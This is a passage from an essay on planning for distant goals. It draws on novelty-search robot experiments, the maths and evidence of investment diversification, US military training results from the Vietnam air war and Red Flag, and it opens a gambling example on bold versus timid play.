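### Stepping stones that do not resemble the goal

Working backwards can only find steps that someone thinks of, and useful steps towards a distant goal may look nothing like the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you try to pull your fingers out. To get free, you first have to push them further in.

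They tested the idea on simulated robots in mazes. A program repeatedly copied the small neural networks that steered the highest-scoring robots, with random changes. In one version, a robot scored more the closer it finished to the exit. In the other, called novelty search, it scored more the further it finished from the places other robots had reached:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is where the robot finished, μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest places where other robots finished, and dist measures the distance between two places. A third version chose robots at random. Each version had 40 runs on each maze and could test up to 250,000 robots per run.

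| What the program rewarded | Medium maze: runs solved | Medium maze: average robots tested | Hard maze: runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing somewhere new | 40 | 18,274 | 39 |
| Finishing near the exit | 40 | 56,334 | 3 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 21 | – | 4 |

In the hard maze, dead ends led towards the exit and the real route first led away from it. Rewarding robots for being close to the exit therefore filled the dead ends with robots and did no better than chance. Lehman and Stanley found a similar but smaller effect with simulated two-legged robots that had 15 seconds to walk as far as they could. Novelty search produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres when the program rewarded distance.

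These results are strong evidence that closeness to a goal can be a bad proxy for a good position. They are not evidence against working backwards, because the losing method didn't involve working out what would have to be true for a robot to reach the exit. Tracing the maze back from the exit would have shown that the route begins by leading away from it.

Novelty search also had advantages that a person with a distant goal usually lacks. It needed about 35,000 robots on average to solve the hard maze, and a failed robot did no harm, whereas a student can try only a few careers. The outer walls also helped. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them, robots could always find somewhere new to finish in the empty space outside, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Rewarding closeness to the exit solved it in 2. Novelty search also did worse when the program treated all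 places at the same distance from the exit as the same place, solving the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

For goal-robust power, it matters more whether the robots had learned anything they could use elsewhere. Velez and Clune (2014), in *Novelty search creates robots with general skills for exploration*, tested this by moving successful robots to a new maze and measuring how much of it they covered. They concluded that the robots had gained general skills. A skill that still works in a different maze is much more like a good position than a memorised route is.

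### Working from both ends

The essayist Paul Graham, quoted in The American Conservative, tells school leavers to "work forward from promising situations" instead of back from a goal. This is sensible for people who don't yet know what they want, but someone with a fixed goal can't tell whether a situation is promising without thinking about the goal. *have an unreasonably specific story about the future*, a LessWrong forum post, recommends the opposite approach. It argues that if you can't imagine even one concrete way your plan would lead to what you want, that is a very bad sign.

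One concrete story is a good test of a plan, but relying on that story is dangerous. Before the Second World War, Japanese naval planners expected a war with the United States to be decided by one great fleet battle, like their victory over Russia at Tsushima in 1905. They prepared their ships and submarines for that battle and neglected the protection of merchant ships, which American submarines then sank in huge numbers. The planners had worked backwards from one way of winning, when they should have started from victory itself and looked for other ways to achieve it.

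Working backwards and building up general advantages can also support each other. A chess player who knows how to force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king knows that an extra rook is usually enough to win. She can then try to win material in the middle of the game without knowing which checkmate she will give. She works backwards from the end to learn what counts as an advantage, then forwards from her current position to find a way to get it.

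Working backwards also greatly reduces the number of sequences to check. If each step of a six-step problem has ten options, a search from the start must check a million sequences. If there are also ten ways into each position, searching three steps from each end means checking only about 2,000, provided the two searches meet. The Sokoban network learned to do something similar.

A student who wants a job in technology can work backwards to what she will need whichever employer she applies to: evidence that she can program, somebody willing to recommend her and enough money to live on while she looks. Working forwards from where she is now, she can see that a degree, a summer job or a project with friends would supply some of these.

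She may still miss a stepping stone that she could not have reasoned her way to. Lehman and Stanley suggest using novelty search to find rough solutions and then improving them with a measure of closeness to the goal, or rewarding both at once. They describe experiments by Mouret (2009) on the same maze task, in which rewarding novelty alone found solutions fastest, but rewarding novelty and closeness to the goal together found more exact ones. For the student, exploring is most worthwhile while mistakes do little harm, for instance in an optional course outside her subject, and less so once a failed experiment would use up the savings she needs for her job search.

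## Spreading exposure so that no single failure is decisive: investing

Someone saving for retirement or a deposit on a house aims to have a certain sum by a certain date. Levinstein and Rushing say a diversified portfolio is usually a better plan than betting on a single stock, because it holds up better against fluctuations she can't predict. They note that beginners often get the simpler advice to buy an index fund, which holds shares in every company on a published list. With a few assumptions about how share prices move, we can calculate how much diversification improves her chance of reaching her sum, and which sums it makes her less likely to reach.

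### How much risk diversification removes

The usual measure of an investment's risk is its volatility, the standard deviation of its yearly return. Suppose an investor divides her money equally among n companies. Each company's shares have volatility σ, and the returns of any two have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they don't tend to move together and 1 if they always move together.

Each company makes up 1/n of the portfolio. The variance of the whole (its volatility squared) therefore contains n terms of σ²/n², one for each company, and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ²/n², which count each pair of companies twice. Adding them up gives

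σₚ² = σ²/n + (1 − 1/n) ρσ²

As n grows, the first part shrinks towards zero but the second grows towards ρσ². So the portfolio's volatility can never fall below σ√ρ, however many companies she adds. The table shows the result when each company's volatility is 40%.

| Companies held | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.16 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 12.6% | 19.8% | 36.2% |
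| 100 | 4.0% | 16.4% | 35.8% |
| No limit | 0% | 16.0% | 35.8% |

If the returns of any two companies have a correlation of 0.16, holding ten companies instead of one halves the volatility, but adding ninety more lowers it by only another 3.4 percentage points. The remaining volatility comes from events that affect every company, such as a recession. Similarly, fallbacks don't protect against a cause of failure they share with the main route.

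### Doubling the money, or multiplying it by twenty

Now compare an investor who holds one stock with a volatility of 40% and another who holds a diversified portfolio with a volatility of 16%. Both have an expected return of 8% a year, continuously compounded, and both leave the money alone for 20 years. If returns are lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the growth follows a normal distribution, the probability of multiplying the money by at least K in T years is

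P = Φ( [(m − σ²/2)T − ln K] / (σ√T) )

where m is the expected return and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| Target after 20 years | One stock | Diversified portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| At least the original sum | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Twice the sum | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| Five times | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Ten times | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Twenty times | 0.05 | 0.01 |

On average, both investors end up with about five times what they started with. But the median result is 3.8 times the original sum for the portfolio and no gain for the single stock, whose average is pulled up by a few enormous gains. Volatility reduces the growth an investor can typically expect, because gains and losses of the same percentage don't cancel out. A stock that rises by 50% and then falls by 50% has lost a quarter of its value. The formula subtracts σ²/2 to account for this effect.

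Diversification is therefore the better choice for a moderate target and concentration for an extreme one. The two are equally good where

ln K = (m + σ₁σ₂/2)T

with σ₁ and σ₂ as the two volatilities. Here that is a gain of about 9.4 times. Somebody who needs twice her money should diversify, but somebody for whom anything less than twenty times is useless has a better chance with one stock, though still only one in twenty. This is the kind of fragile plan that Levinstein and Rushing allow as an exception.

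What counts as extreme also depends on the deadline. If the same investors have only five years, the crossover falls to 1.75 times, and the single stock becomes more likely to double their money (22% against 16%). An investor who can change her holdings along the way has other options, including policies designed to maximise the chance of reaching a target by a deadline.

The example assumes that the investor can't tell good stocks from bad ones. A skilled investor could choose a stock with a higher expected return, but it would have to be much higher to match the portfolio's 82% chance of doubling in 20 years. A single stock with a volatility of 40% would need an expected return of almost 20% a year. The lognormal model also favors the single stock, because it assumes that a price never reaches zero, and companies do go bankrupt.

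Retirement savers show a mild version of the same pattern. Vanguard's *How America Saves 2026* (2026) compares customers who kept everything in one target-date fund, a diversified fund that usually moves from shares into bonds as retirement approaches, with customers who chose their own investments. Over the five years to 2025, the middle 90% of target-date investors earned between 5.6% and 13.2% a year, while the range for those who chose their own investments was wider, from 2.6% to 14.2%. Some of the low returns must belong to cautious people who held no shares, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversification.

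### A century of American shares

In *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets*, Bessembinder (2026) calculated the returns on 29,754 American stocks between 1926 and 2025. The average stock returned over 30,000% while it was listed, but the median stock lost 6.9%.

He also measured how much more each company's shareholders gained than they would have from Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government. The total was $91 trillion, and 46 of the 29,081 companies accounted for half of it. In his earlier study, which stopped in 2016, 89 companies accounted for half of the total. The change is due to the last nine years, when shareholders gained $48 trillion. Thirteen companies produced half of that, and Nvidia alone produced 9%.

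The whole net gain of $91 trillion is attributable to 1,082 companies, or 3.7%. About 41% of companies created wealth for shareholders, but the other 59% did worse than Treasury bills, losing $10.7 trillion between them, and the gains of another 10,802 companies only offset those losses. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Best investments over the last 100 years?* (2026), from Bessembinder's own university, misstates this result as fewer than 4% of companies having created wealth. The pattern extends beyond the United States. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?* reports that 2.4% of companies worldwide account for all the net gains between 1991 and 2020.

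Powell argues in *100 years, 29,000 stocks, 46 winners* that anyone who holds only 30 or 50 stocks is likely to miss the few that matter. This is clearly right for the very biggest winners. If you picked 30 companies at random from Bessembinder's list, you would have less than a 5% chance of including any of the 46, though about a 68% chance of including at least one of the 1,082.

A small portfolio doesn't necessarily earn less on average. Random selections that miss the winners do worse than the market, but the few that include one do much better. The winners weren't necessarily better bets at the start, either. Bessembinder points out that gains have no limit while shareholders can't lose more than they put in, which is enough to make results very uneven. In the 20-year example, if all the stocks had identical prospects and a correlation of 0.16, about 5% of them would still end up with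 half the money.

His figures are therefore good evidence that a single stock is a poor way to reach a moderate target, and they also fit the other half of the crossover. A dollar invested in the American market grew to about $15,000 over the century, while a dollar in Altria, the tobacco company with the highest return, grew to $4.4 million. An investor who needed millions from her dollar could not have got them from an index fund, but she would have had to choose Altria in 1926. *46 firms accounted for half the wealth generated by the stock market* (Morrow, 2026) quotes an interview in which Bessembinder stresses how different it is to identify such stocks in advance and in hindsight.

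### Equal shares against calculated ones

Dividing money equally ignores everything an investor knows about the assets. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz showed how to use each asset's expected return, volatility and correlation with every other asset to calculate the portfolio with the highest expected return for a given variance. With perfect information, this portfolio's expected return is at least as high as that of an equal split with the same variance, and usually much higher.

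Investors have to estimate all these numbers from past returns. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2005), in *1/N*, tested whether the calculation is still worth doing. They applied fourteen methods, many designed to cope with errors in the estimates, to seven sets of monthly returns. Each month they used each method to choose a portfolio from only the previous 120 months of data, then recorded how that portfolio did in the following month. None of the fourteen was consistently better than equal shares.

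They measured performance mainly by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation. For portfolios made up of different sectors of the American market, Markowitz's method had a monthly ratio of 0.38 when they gave it the whole period's returns in advance, and 0.08 when it could use only past data. Dividing the money equally among the sectors gave a ratio of 0.19.

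A small error in estimated returns can produce a huge error in an optimized portfolio. DeMiguel and colleagues consider two assets, each with an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, whose correlation is 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. If the investor wrongly estimates the first asset's return at 9%, optimization puts 635% of her wealth in the first asset and −535% in the second. She would have to borrow and sell more than five times her wealth in the second asset to buy the first. In a year when the second asset returned three percentage points more than the first, she would end up about 18 points behind someone who had split the money evenly.

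They call this an extreme example, but the mistake is common. With ten years of returns on two such assets, the estimated difference between them is typically off by about 0.9 percentage points.

Estimation gets harder as the number of assets grows. An investor has to estimate 350 numbers for 25 assets (25 expected returns, 25 volatilities and 300 correlations) and 1,325 for 50. DeMiguel and colleagues calculate that Markowitz's method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and over 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Most of the error comes from estimating expected returns. The method with the best Sharpe ratios overall did not use them; it used only volatilities and correlations, and never sold borrowed assets.

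Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the comparison with data up to 2023. More methods beat equal shares on some sets of returns than before, but none beat them on all sets. Markowitz's method had a ratio of 0.42 against 0.19 for equal shares on a set of 24 American portfolios, but 0.06 against 0.22 on a set of industry portfolios. To choose the better method, an investor would have needed to know in advance which case applied to her.

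Equal shares may do well not only because the alternatives are weak. Yuan and Zhou (2023), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, prove that the Sharpe ratio of an equal-share portfolio approaches the best possible as the number of assets grows, provided that a single shared factor drives all the returns and the remaining risks can be diversified away. They doubt that this condition holds exactly for large American companies. They also find that combining equal shares with an estimated portfolio does better than equal shares alone when there are few assets and a lot of data.

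Dividing money equally among assets is attractive to a saver with a distant goal because it doesn't require estimates that are probably wrong. But the result depends on which assets are on the list, much as the robustness ratio depended on how the hospital officials divided up their options. If a pension plan offers nine share funds and one bond fund, a saver who puts the same amount into each has 90% of her money in shares. If it offers one of each, she has 50%. DeMiguel and colleagues cite research by Benartzi and Thaler showing that many people divide their money this way.

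### When everything falls together

A correlation calculated over many years can be a poor guide to the worst months. Page and Panariello (2018), in *When Diversification Fails*, studied monthly returns on American and foreign shares from 1970 to 2017. The correlation between the two was −0.17 in the best 1% of months for American shares and +0.87 in the worst 1%. Foreign shares thus moved independently of American shares in the best months but fell with them in the worst, when American investors most needed protection.

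One per cent of that period is only about six months, so Page and Panariello also gave some weight to less extreme months. A correlation calculated only from extreme months will differ from the overall figure even if the relationship between the two markets never changes. To allow for this, they simulated returns from a normal distribution with the same overall correlation. The simulated correlation fell equally towards both extremes, so the method does not explain the large difference between good and bad months in the real data.

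They found similar differences for property, hedge funds and corporate bonds. They cite the economist Robert Merton's explanation for bonds. While a company is healthy, its bondholders receive fixed payments whatever happens to its share price. When it is close to bankruptcy, they can expect to be left with whatever the company's assets are worth, so their bonds start to behave like shares. In a crash, many companies come close to bankruptcy at once.

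In 2008 a portfolio spread across American shares, American bonds, foreign shares, emerging markets and property did 9 percentage points worse than one made up of 60% American shares and 40% American bonds. Most of the assets in the more diversified portfolio were exposed to the same crisis. Page and Panariello still call it an exaggeration to say that all correlations go to 1 in a crisis. Bonds helped in months when shares fell sharply, although shares did not help in months when bonds fell sharply. Page and Panariello work for T. Rowe Price, an investment company with a commercial interest in offering alternatives to simple diversification, but the company's summary, *When Diversification Fails*, says that the study is not an argument against diversifying.

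How much a crash matters depends on what the saver can still do about it. Suppose the diversified investor in the 20-year example suffers an extra 40% fall just before her deadline. Her chance of having doubled her money drops from 82% to 58%. If the fall comes ten years earlier, prices don't recover and she does nothing, her chance drops by the same amount. But with ten years left she can still save more each month or plan to retire later, which she can't do in the final week.

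### When the goal depends on the same thing as the money

At the end of 2000, employees of the energy company Enron held 62% of their main retirement plan in Enron shares. Purcell (2002) reports in *The Enron Bankruptcy and Employer Stock in Retirement Plans* that the share price fell from more than $80 in January 2001 to less than 70 cents a year later. If nobody had sold, the plan would have lost about three-fifths of its value. Enron estimated that employees had bought 89% of these shares themselves and received the rest as company contributions.

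The Los Angeles Times article *Betting It All on Company Stock Is Risky Business* described Gary Kemper, a maintenance foreman who lost nearly $200,000 and his hope of retiring at 62. Employees also alleged in a lawsuit that the company had suspended trading in the plan while the stock price was falling, so they could not move their money.

Workers in this position faced high volatility and could also lose their jobs and much of their savings together, as the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, warned after the collapse. Suppose a worker's employer has a 5% chance of going bankrupt, and so does an unrelated company of the same size. If she puts all her savings into her employer's shares, she has a 5% chance of losing both her job and her savings. If she puts them all into the other company, the chance is 0.25%. Her savings are undiversified and equally volatile either way, but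 with the other company she is one-twentieth as likely to lose them along with her job.

Enron was an unusually bad case. At about the same time, Procter & Gamble employees had 91.5% of their retirement plan in the company's shares, and the company did not collapse. Still, for traditional pensions, where the employer promises a fixed income, American law limits the employer's shares to 10% of the fund. Purcell notes that Congress had generally exempted plans like Enron's from such limits.

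Savers have since moved away from their employers' shares. Among Vanguard's customers whose plans offer company shares, the proportion with more than 20% of their account in those shares fell from 24% in 2016 to 10% in 2025. Yet Vanguard reports that most participants still consider their employer's shares safer than a diversified fund.

Savers can also benefit from matching their money to their goal. A traveller who has to pay a hotel bill of 1,000 euros next year can be sure of paying it if she sets that amount aside in euros now. If she spreads it over ten currencies, she will be short whenever the other nine fall against the euro. Diversification is useful when nobody knows which asset will be worth enough when the money is needed, but she already knows she will need euros.

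## Preparing people for events no plan foresees: military training

An army preparing for an unknown future has to train the people who will decide what to do, whereas an investor can prepare by owning many assets. The military advice to "train as you fight" means practising in conditions as close as possible to real combat, and Levinstein and Rushing give it as an example of setting yourself up for success. People who have trained well can do more with the same equipment, just as a strong chess player can do more with the same position.

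The Defense Science Board's *Training Superiority & Training Surprise* (2001), a report by a panel that advises the US Department of Defense, gives an example. In 1972 tests, the TOW anti-tank missile hit targets up to 3.75 kilometres away. But between 1988 and 1990, soldiers in training used it at no more than 1.5 kilometres, because the Army hadn't taught them to use it at longer ranges.

Crews that train against opponents who can act freely have to respond to events nobody scripted, rather than just getting better at one list of actions by flying the same attack route repeatedly. In *US Combat Training, Operational Art, and Strategic Competence*, Watts (2008) explains the benefit with Gary Klein's research on firefighters, nurses, tank commanders and others who decide under time pressure. They usually recognise a situation as similar to one they have met before and take the first action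 that seems likely to work, without comparing options. Realistic training gives them more situations to recognise, though it can mislead them when a new situation only looks like an old one.

### What Moltke said about plans

The saying that no plan survives contact with the enemy shortens a remark by the Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke. He wrote in his essay "On Strategy" (1871) that "no plan of operations extends with any certainty beyond the first contact" with the enemy's main force (translation reproduced on WIST, a quotations website). He reasoned that victory or defeat changes the situation so much that nobody can see past the first battle, whose result then becomes the basis for new decisions.

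Moltke's remark still allows for extensive planning of what happens before the battle, such as how to bring troops and ammunition to the right place, but after the battle the commander needs a policy. *There's an old saying* (Garson, 2012) quotes an older English version of the remark, found through a book search, which adds that only uninitiated civilians think a campaign follows a plan settled in every detail beforehand.

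Levinstein and Rushing also quote a remark that the US Navy does well in war because war is chaos and Americans practise chaos every day. They say only that the German admiral Karl Dönitz "allegedly" made it, so it isn't good evidence of what an enemy commander thought.

### The Navy and the Air Force over Vietnam

The air war over North Vietnam is the best-known test of realistic training. The US Navy and US Air Force flew the F-4 Phantom, a fast two-seat fighter, against Soviet-built MiG fighters. Angevine (2020), in *Adapting to Disruption*, reports that American aircraft shot down 118 MiGs between 1965 and 1968 and lost 55 aircraft to them. That exchange ratio of 2.1 to 1 was much worse than the Air Force's in Korea. Scarbro (2019), in *Improve F/A-18 Super Hornet Training and Readiness with More Missiles*, counts nearly 360 engagements from June 1965 to September 1968, so at least about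 half must have ended with no aircraft shot down.

The United States stopped bombing North Vietnam in late 1968 and resumed on a large scale in 1972. Before the halt, the Navy ordered Captain Frank Ault to find out why its fighters were doing so badly. He made 242 recommendations, many about missiles, and one led to the Navy Fighter Weapons School, better known as Topgun. The school opened in late 1968 and gave crews 75 hours in the classroom and 45 in the air, mostly against aircraft similar to MiGs in size and performance. By mid-1972, more than 200 aviators had taken the course and gone back to teach their squadrons.

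The Air Force mainly changed its equipment. A study of its losses had found that MiG-21s often attacked from behind, almost unseen, and concluded that pilots needed better information about where the enemy was. The Air Force also bought a version of the F-4 with a built-in gun and tried new missiles. Its commanders considered changing the training but did not, because they were under too much pressure to send pilots to the war. In the years before the war, its pilots had flown more than 100 practice missions against ground targets every six months but only six against other aircraft.

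Watts and Angevine give these figures for the months before the halt and after the bombing resumed:

| Service and period | MiGs shot down | Aircraft lost to MiGs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy F-4s, October 1967 to October 1968 | 3 | 6 | 0.5 to 1 |
| All Navy fighters, October 1967 to October 1968 | 9 | 6 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Navy F-4s, January 1972 to January 1973 | 24 | 2 | 12 to 1 |
| Air Force, October 1967 to March 1968 | 27 | 24 | 1.1 to 1 |
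| Air Force, January 1972 to January 1973 | 48 | 24 | 2 to 1 |

Other writers give different ratios, partly because they count different months and aircraft. The Defense Science Board reports that the Navy's ratio rose from about 2 to 1 before 1969 to 12.5 to 1 in 1970–73, while the Air Force's stayed at about 2 to 1. From Balloons to Drones' *Making a MiG-Killer* reports a smaller rise for the Navy, from 3 to 1 in 1968 to 6 to 1 in 1972. The Navy's ratio therefore improved 24-fold, about sixfold or twofold, depending on the source. Angevine says that the Air Force's ratio declined, which is true compared with the whole period from 1965, but it rose compared with the last months before the halt.

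### How much of the difference was due to training?

Watts calls the comparison as close to a controlled experiment as actual combat offers, and gives Topgun most of the credit. The Defense Science Board finds the sample large enough because American pilots shot down 110 MiGs in the first period and 74 in the second. But these totals include both services, and the Navy's ratio of 12 to 1 rests on only two losses. One more loss would have made it 8 to 1, and one fewer 24 to 1.

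Even so, the gap between the services is unlikely to be due to chance. If Navy crews had been no better than Air Force crews, who lost one aircraft for every two MiGs they shot down, about nine of the 26 aircraft shot down in the Navy's fights would have been American. The probability of two or fewer is about one in 400. This calculation treats each loss as independent, so it somewhat overstates the evidence if one bad day could bring several losses.

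The 24-fold improvement is less reliable. The Navy ordered its investigation because its results had become so bad, and an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a better one anyway. The Navy's ratio for all of 1965–68 is a fairer starting point.

The Navy also had better missiles in 1972. Its newest Sidewinder, which homes in on heat, scored 23 kills in 50 shots. The Air Force tried to launch its own new version 31 times and got four kills. Training may still explain part of this advantage, because Topgun instructors told crews to avoid the unreliable radar-guided Sparrow. The Navy used the Sidewinder for 23 of its 24 kills, while the Air Force used the Sparrow for 30 of its 48.

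The two services also flew different missions. According to HistoryNet, the Navy mostly attacked targets near the coast, where radar ships could warn its pilots, and its fighters could look for MiGs. Air Force fighters often had to stay close to the bombers they were escorting. Of the Air Force aircraft that MiGs shot down, 65% were fighting from a defensive position, compared with 20% for the Navy and Marines.

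Better information also helped the Air Force. In late July 1972 it began using Teaball, a centre in Thailand that combined radar with intercepted enemy radio messages and told pilots where the MiGs were. From then on its kill ratio was almost 4 to 1. Since it lost only six aircraft to MiGs in those months, its ratio earlier in 1972 must have been roughly 1.4 to 1. Morgan (2025), in *The Same Fight Two Ways*, presents the Air Force as a service that relied on technical fixes and suffered for it, but Teaball seems to have helped when its equipment worked.

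The two services' crews also differed in experience. The Air Force required no pilot to serve a second tour until every pilot had served one, and the average experience of its fighter pilots in their type of aircraft fell from more than 500 hours in 1965 to 240 in June 1968. Navy crews usually returned for several cruises. The published ratios compare whole services, not Topgun graduates with other Navy crews, so they can't separate the effect of the course from that of combat experience.

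Some of the best evidence for training comes from the crews. In interviews after the war, Air Force F-4 crews gave the Navy's training as the main reason for its higher ratio. Navy aviators returning from second tours said that fighting MiGs was like Topgun, except that the enemy was less than half as good. The watchdog group POGO's *Reforming America's Overhyped Airpower* dismisses Topgun's fame as hype and says the school taught tactics that the Air Force's own weapons school had developed a dozen years earlier. If so, that supports the case for practice, because the Air Force already knew the tactics and its crews still did worse.

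Training probably accounts for a good deal of the gap between 12 to 1 and 2 to 1. But missiles, radar, missions and experience also contributed, and these figures don't show how much each factor mattered.

### Surviving the first ten missions

Richard Suter, an Air Force officer who had served in Vietnam, noticed that since the First World War most aircrew losses had come in a crew's first ten missions. He helped persuade the Air Force to start Red Flag, an exercise in Nevada that began in November 1975. Crews spend two weeks flying against pilots who imitate the enemy, so that they can make their early mistakes without dying.

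The Army had a similar reason for opening its National Training Center in the California desert. Watts cites the historian John Shy's assessment of ten first battles in American wars between 1776 and 1965. The Army lost five, won four with heavy losses and won only one with light losses. General William DePuy had seen the effects of inexperience in Normandy in 1944, where his division lost as many infantry soldiers in six weeks as it had started with. A new lieutenant there could expect to last two weeks, compared with ten weeks five months later.

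From 1981, battalions went to the centre for two weeks of mock battles. The Defense Science Board's *Training for Future Conflicts* (2003) lists the main elements of such training: a realistic war, careful measurement of everything that happens, and frank reviews after each battle, all repeated for a few weeks. The board's earlier report also lists a skilled opposing force that is free to win and an expectation that the visiting units will fail.

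All this assumes that people survive later fights because they have learned from earlier ones. In data H. K. Weiss collected from the Second World War and Korea, a new pilot had less than a 50% chance of winning a fight in which somebody was shot down, while a pilot with five kills had a 95% chance. Weiss thought this was because the best pilots had survived, not because pilots had learned from their fights.

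His explanation can produce the same numbers. Suppose half of all new pilots win 95% of such fights, the other half win 5%, and nobody learns anything. New pilots then win 50% of the time on average. About 77% of the good pilots survive five fights, but only about one in three million of the bad ones does. Nearly everyone with five kills is therefore a good pilot, with a 95% chance of winning the next fight. If this were the full explanation, Red Flag could do little to help new crews.

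Real pilots can't differ that sharply, so learning probably explains part of the pattern. The Defense Science Board argues that Topgun proved this, but the argument is only as strong as the Vietnam comparison.

### What training measurably changes

Practice ranges provide better measurements. In 1990 the Center for Naval Analyses reviewed 241 bombing runs by Navy pilots on an advanced course. Their average miss, about 200 feet at the start, halved in the first four hours of flying and was down to 60 feet after 14 hours. But 45 days after the course, the pilots were no more accurate than before it.

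After a skill fades, people may still be able to relearn it quickly. In their first week on the range at Fallon, Nevada, one group of Navy crews hit 30% of their targets, and by the third week they hit 70%. About four months later, in the 1998 attacks on Iraq, crews hit 40% on the first night and were back to 70% on the third. The Defense Science Board warns that other things may have affected these results, and targets in a war aren't the same as targets on a range. Still, someone who doesn't know when she will need a skill may be well placed if she can recover it in days.

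Units, like individuals, can forget what they learned in training. The board's 2003 report notes that Army units often lose the most people just after training together at a centre. The soldiers who leave take their own skills with them, but the unit has to relearn how to work together.

According to figures from about 1987, two weeks of training at the National Training Center multiplied the likelihood of winning an engagement by 30 for light infantry platoons, by 15 for combined teams of tanks and infantry, and by 5 for larger formations. If these are ratios of probabilities, the platoons had at most a one in thirty chance of winning when they arrived. They also fought the same opposing force on the same ground each time, so part of the gain may have come from learning to beat that opponent there.

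Success in a real war would be more convincing evidence. The board points out that the Army's first battle of the 1991 Gulf War was an overwhelming success after a decade of such training. However, Locke (2009), in *Air Superiority at Red Flag*, observes that the United States was so much stronger than Iraq that the odds heavily favoured it anyway. Locke analysed 299 Red Flag missions to see how losses change with the number of aircraft on each side, but did not examine whether crews who took part did better in later wars.

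### Training for the wrong opponent

Realistic training has to imitate some particular war. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the Navy and the Air Force prepared mainly for a war with the Soviet Union in which their fighters would shoot down slow bombers from a distance, without needing guns or tight turns. Over Vietnam, the fighters met small, agile MiGs, and Torch's *Findings in the Project Red Baron Report* notes that few crews had previous experience against such aircraft.

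The missile tests had the same fault. Nearly all the targets were drones flying straight at high altitude, and some gave off an artificially strong radar signal. The Sparrow's predicted hit rate, based on operational tests, was 71%, but its hit rate in combat before the 1968 halt was less than 9%. More of the same tests would have made the Air Force and the Navy more confident without making the missile better.

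Even excellent training can leave a force unprepared. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US military review concluded that training had given American troops an insurmountable edge in battle. Yet Watts judges that the ground forces were wholly unprepared for the looting and insurgency that followed. The Army later added roadside bombs and hundreds of people playing local residents to the training at another of its centres, in Louisiana.

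A good practice opponent is also expensive to maintain. By 1999 most of the opposing force at Red Flag was ordinary squadrons flying the same types of aircraft as the trainees. While playing the enemy, their pilots practised tactics they would never use. Safety rules can also limit what pilots learn. The Air Force lost 824 aircraft in 1951 and 262 in 1965, after it had restricted how pilots could manoeuvre in practice, but the restrictions gave pilots less chance to learn what to do in a real fight.

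### Varied and repetitive practice

Varying the practice is one way to keep trainees from adapting too closely to a single opponent. In *Specific and Varied Practice of Motor Skill* (1978), Kerr and Booth had eight-year-olds throw beanbags at a target. One group practised only from three feet away, and the other from two and four feet. When both groups threw from three feet, the children who had never practised at that distance were more accurate.

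Hall, Domingues and Cavazos (1994) tested the order of practice instead, in *Contextual Interference Effects with Skilled Baseball Players*. They divided 30 college players into three groups, two of which had twelve extra batting sessions. Each session had 15 fastballs, 15 curveballs and 15 change-ups, which are slower pitches. One group faced the pitches in random order, and the other faced all of one kind before the next. On a later test with pitches in random order, the random-order group had improved by 57%, the group that practised one kind at a time by 25%, and the players with no extra practice by 6%.

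These experiments are small, and the baseball test resembled the random group's practice more closely. In 2024 Czyż and colleagues combined 54 studies of practice order and found that random order helped people retain skills in the laboratory but made almost no difference in applied settings such as sports training. The case for mixing up the order of drills is therefore weak outside the laboratory. Whether training should include different situations is a separate question. It can't be settled from Topgun, because practising against unfamiliar aircraft made the training both more varied and more like the coming war.

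### Reserves and duplicated systems

Trained people still need resources to respond with. Levinstein and Rushing say that armies at war need slack, both to recover from unexpected defeats and to exploit surprise successes, and that they need duplicated systems. Suppose a commander has twelve companies to defend three valleys, and the enemy will attack one valley with a force that takes at least six companies to stop. If she puts four in each valley, she loses wherever the attack comes. If she puts three in each and keeps three in reserve, she can have six in the right valley, provided the reserve arrives before the first three give way. If the attack is weaker than she feared, she can use the reserve to advance.

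Slack also makes retraining possible. During the Vietnam War, the Air Force examined proposals for better training but had no spare aircraft or crews to begin it.

A duplicate is useful only if it works when the main system fails. In 1967 the Air Force wired its newest F-4s to carry only the Falcon, its own heat-seeking missile, so a pilot with a faulty Falcon couldn't use the other American heat-seeking missile, the Sidewinder. The Falcon did so badly that within three months commanders decided to return to the Sidewinder, and mechanics had to rewire the aircraft. The Navy had a better Sidewinder by then, but it didn't fit the Air Force's launch rails.

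Teaball had no adequate backup either. It sent its warnings through a radio relay that tended to fail without notice. After Teaball began, the Air Force lost six aircraft to MiGs, at least three of them while Teaball wasn't working. Angevine reports that the US Navy now regularly trains with its communications disrupted, so that crews have practised working without them before an enemy cuts them off.

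## When a gamble or a commitment does better

Reserves and backups help someone who can absorb a loss and try again. Levinstein and Rushing don't say when their exception, a fragile plan with a small chance of extreme success, is better. The mathematician Lester Dubins and the statistician Leonard Savage worked this out for a gambler who has to reach a fixed sum.

### A gambler with 25 units who needs 100

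A winning bet pays the gambler as much as she staked, and she stops when she has either 100 units or nothing. In bold play she stakes everything she has, or just enough to reach 100 if that is less. In timid play she stakes one unit each time.

If she starts with 25 units and plays boldly, she bets everything each time. Two wins take her to 50 and then 100, and a loss on either bet ruins her. If she has a 45% chance of winning each bet, her chance of reaching 100 is 0.45² = 0.2025. If she has a 55% chance, it is 0.55² = 0.3025.

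Timid play takes more work. Let p be the probability of winning a bet, q the probability of losing it, and f(x) her chance of reaching 100 from x units. One bet takes her to x + 1 or x − 1, so f(x) = p f(x + 1) + q f(x − 1). Rearranging gives

f(x + 1) − f(x) = (q/p) [f(x) − f(x − 1)]

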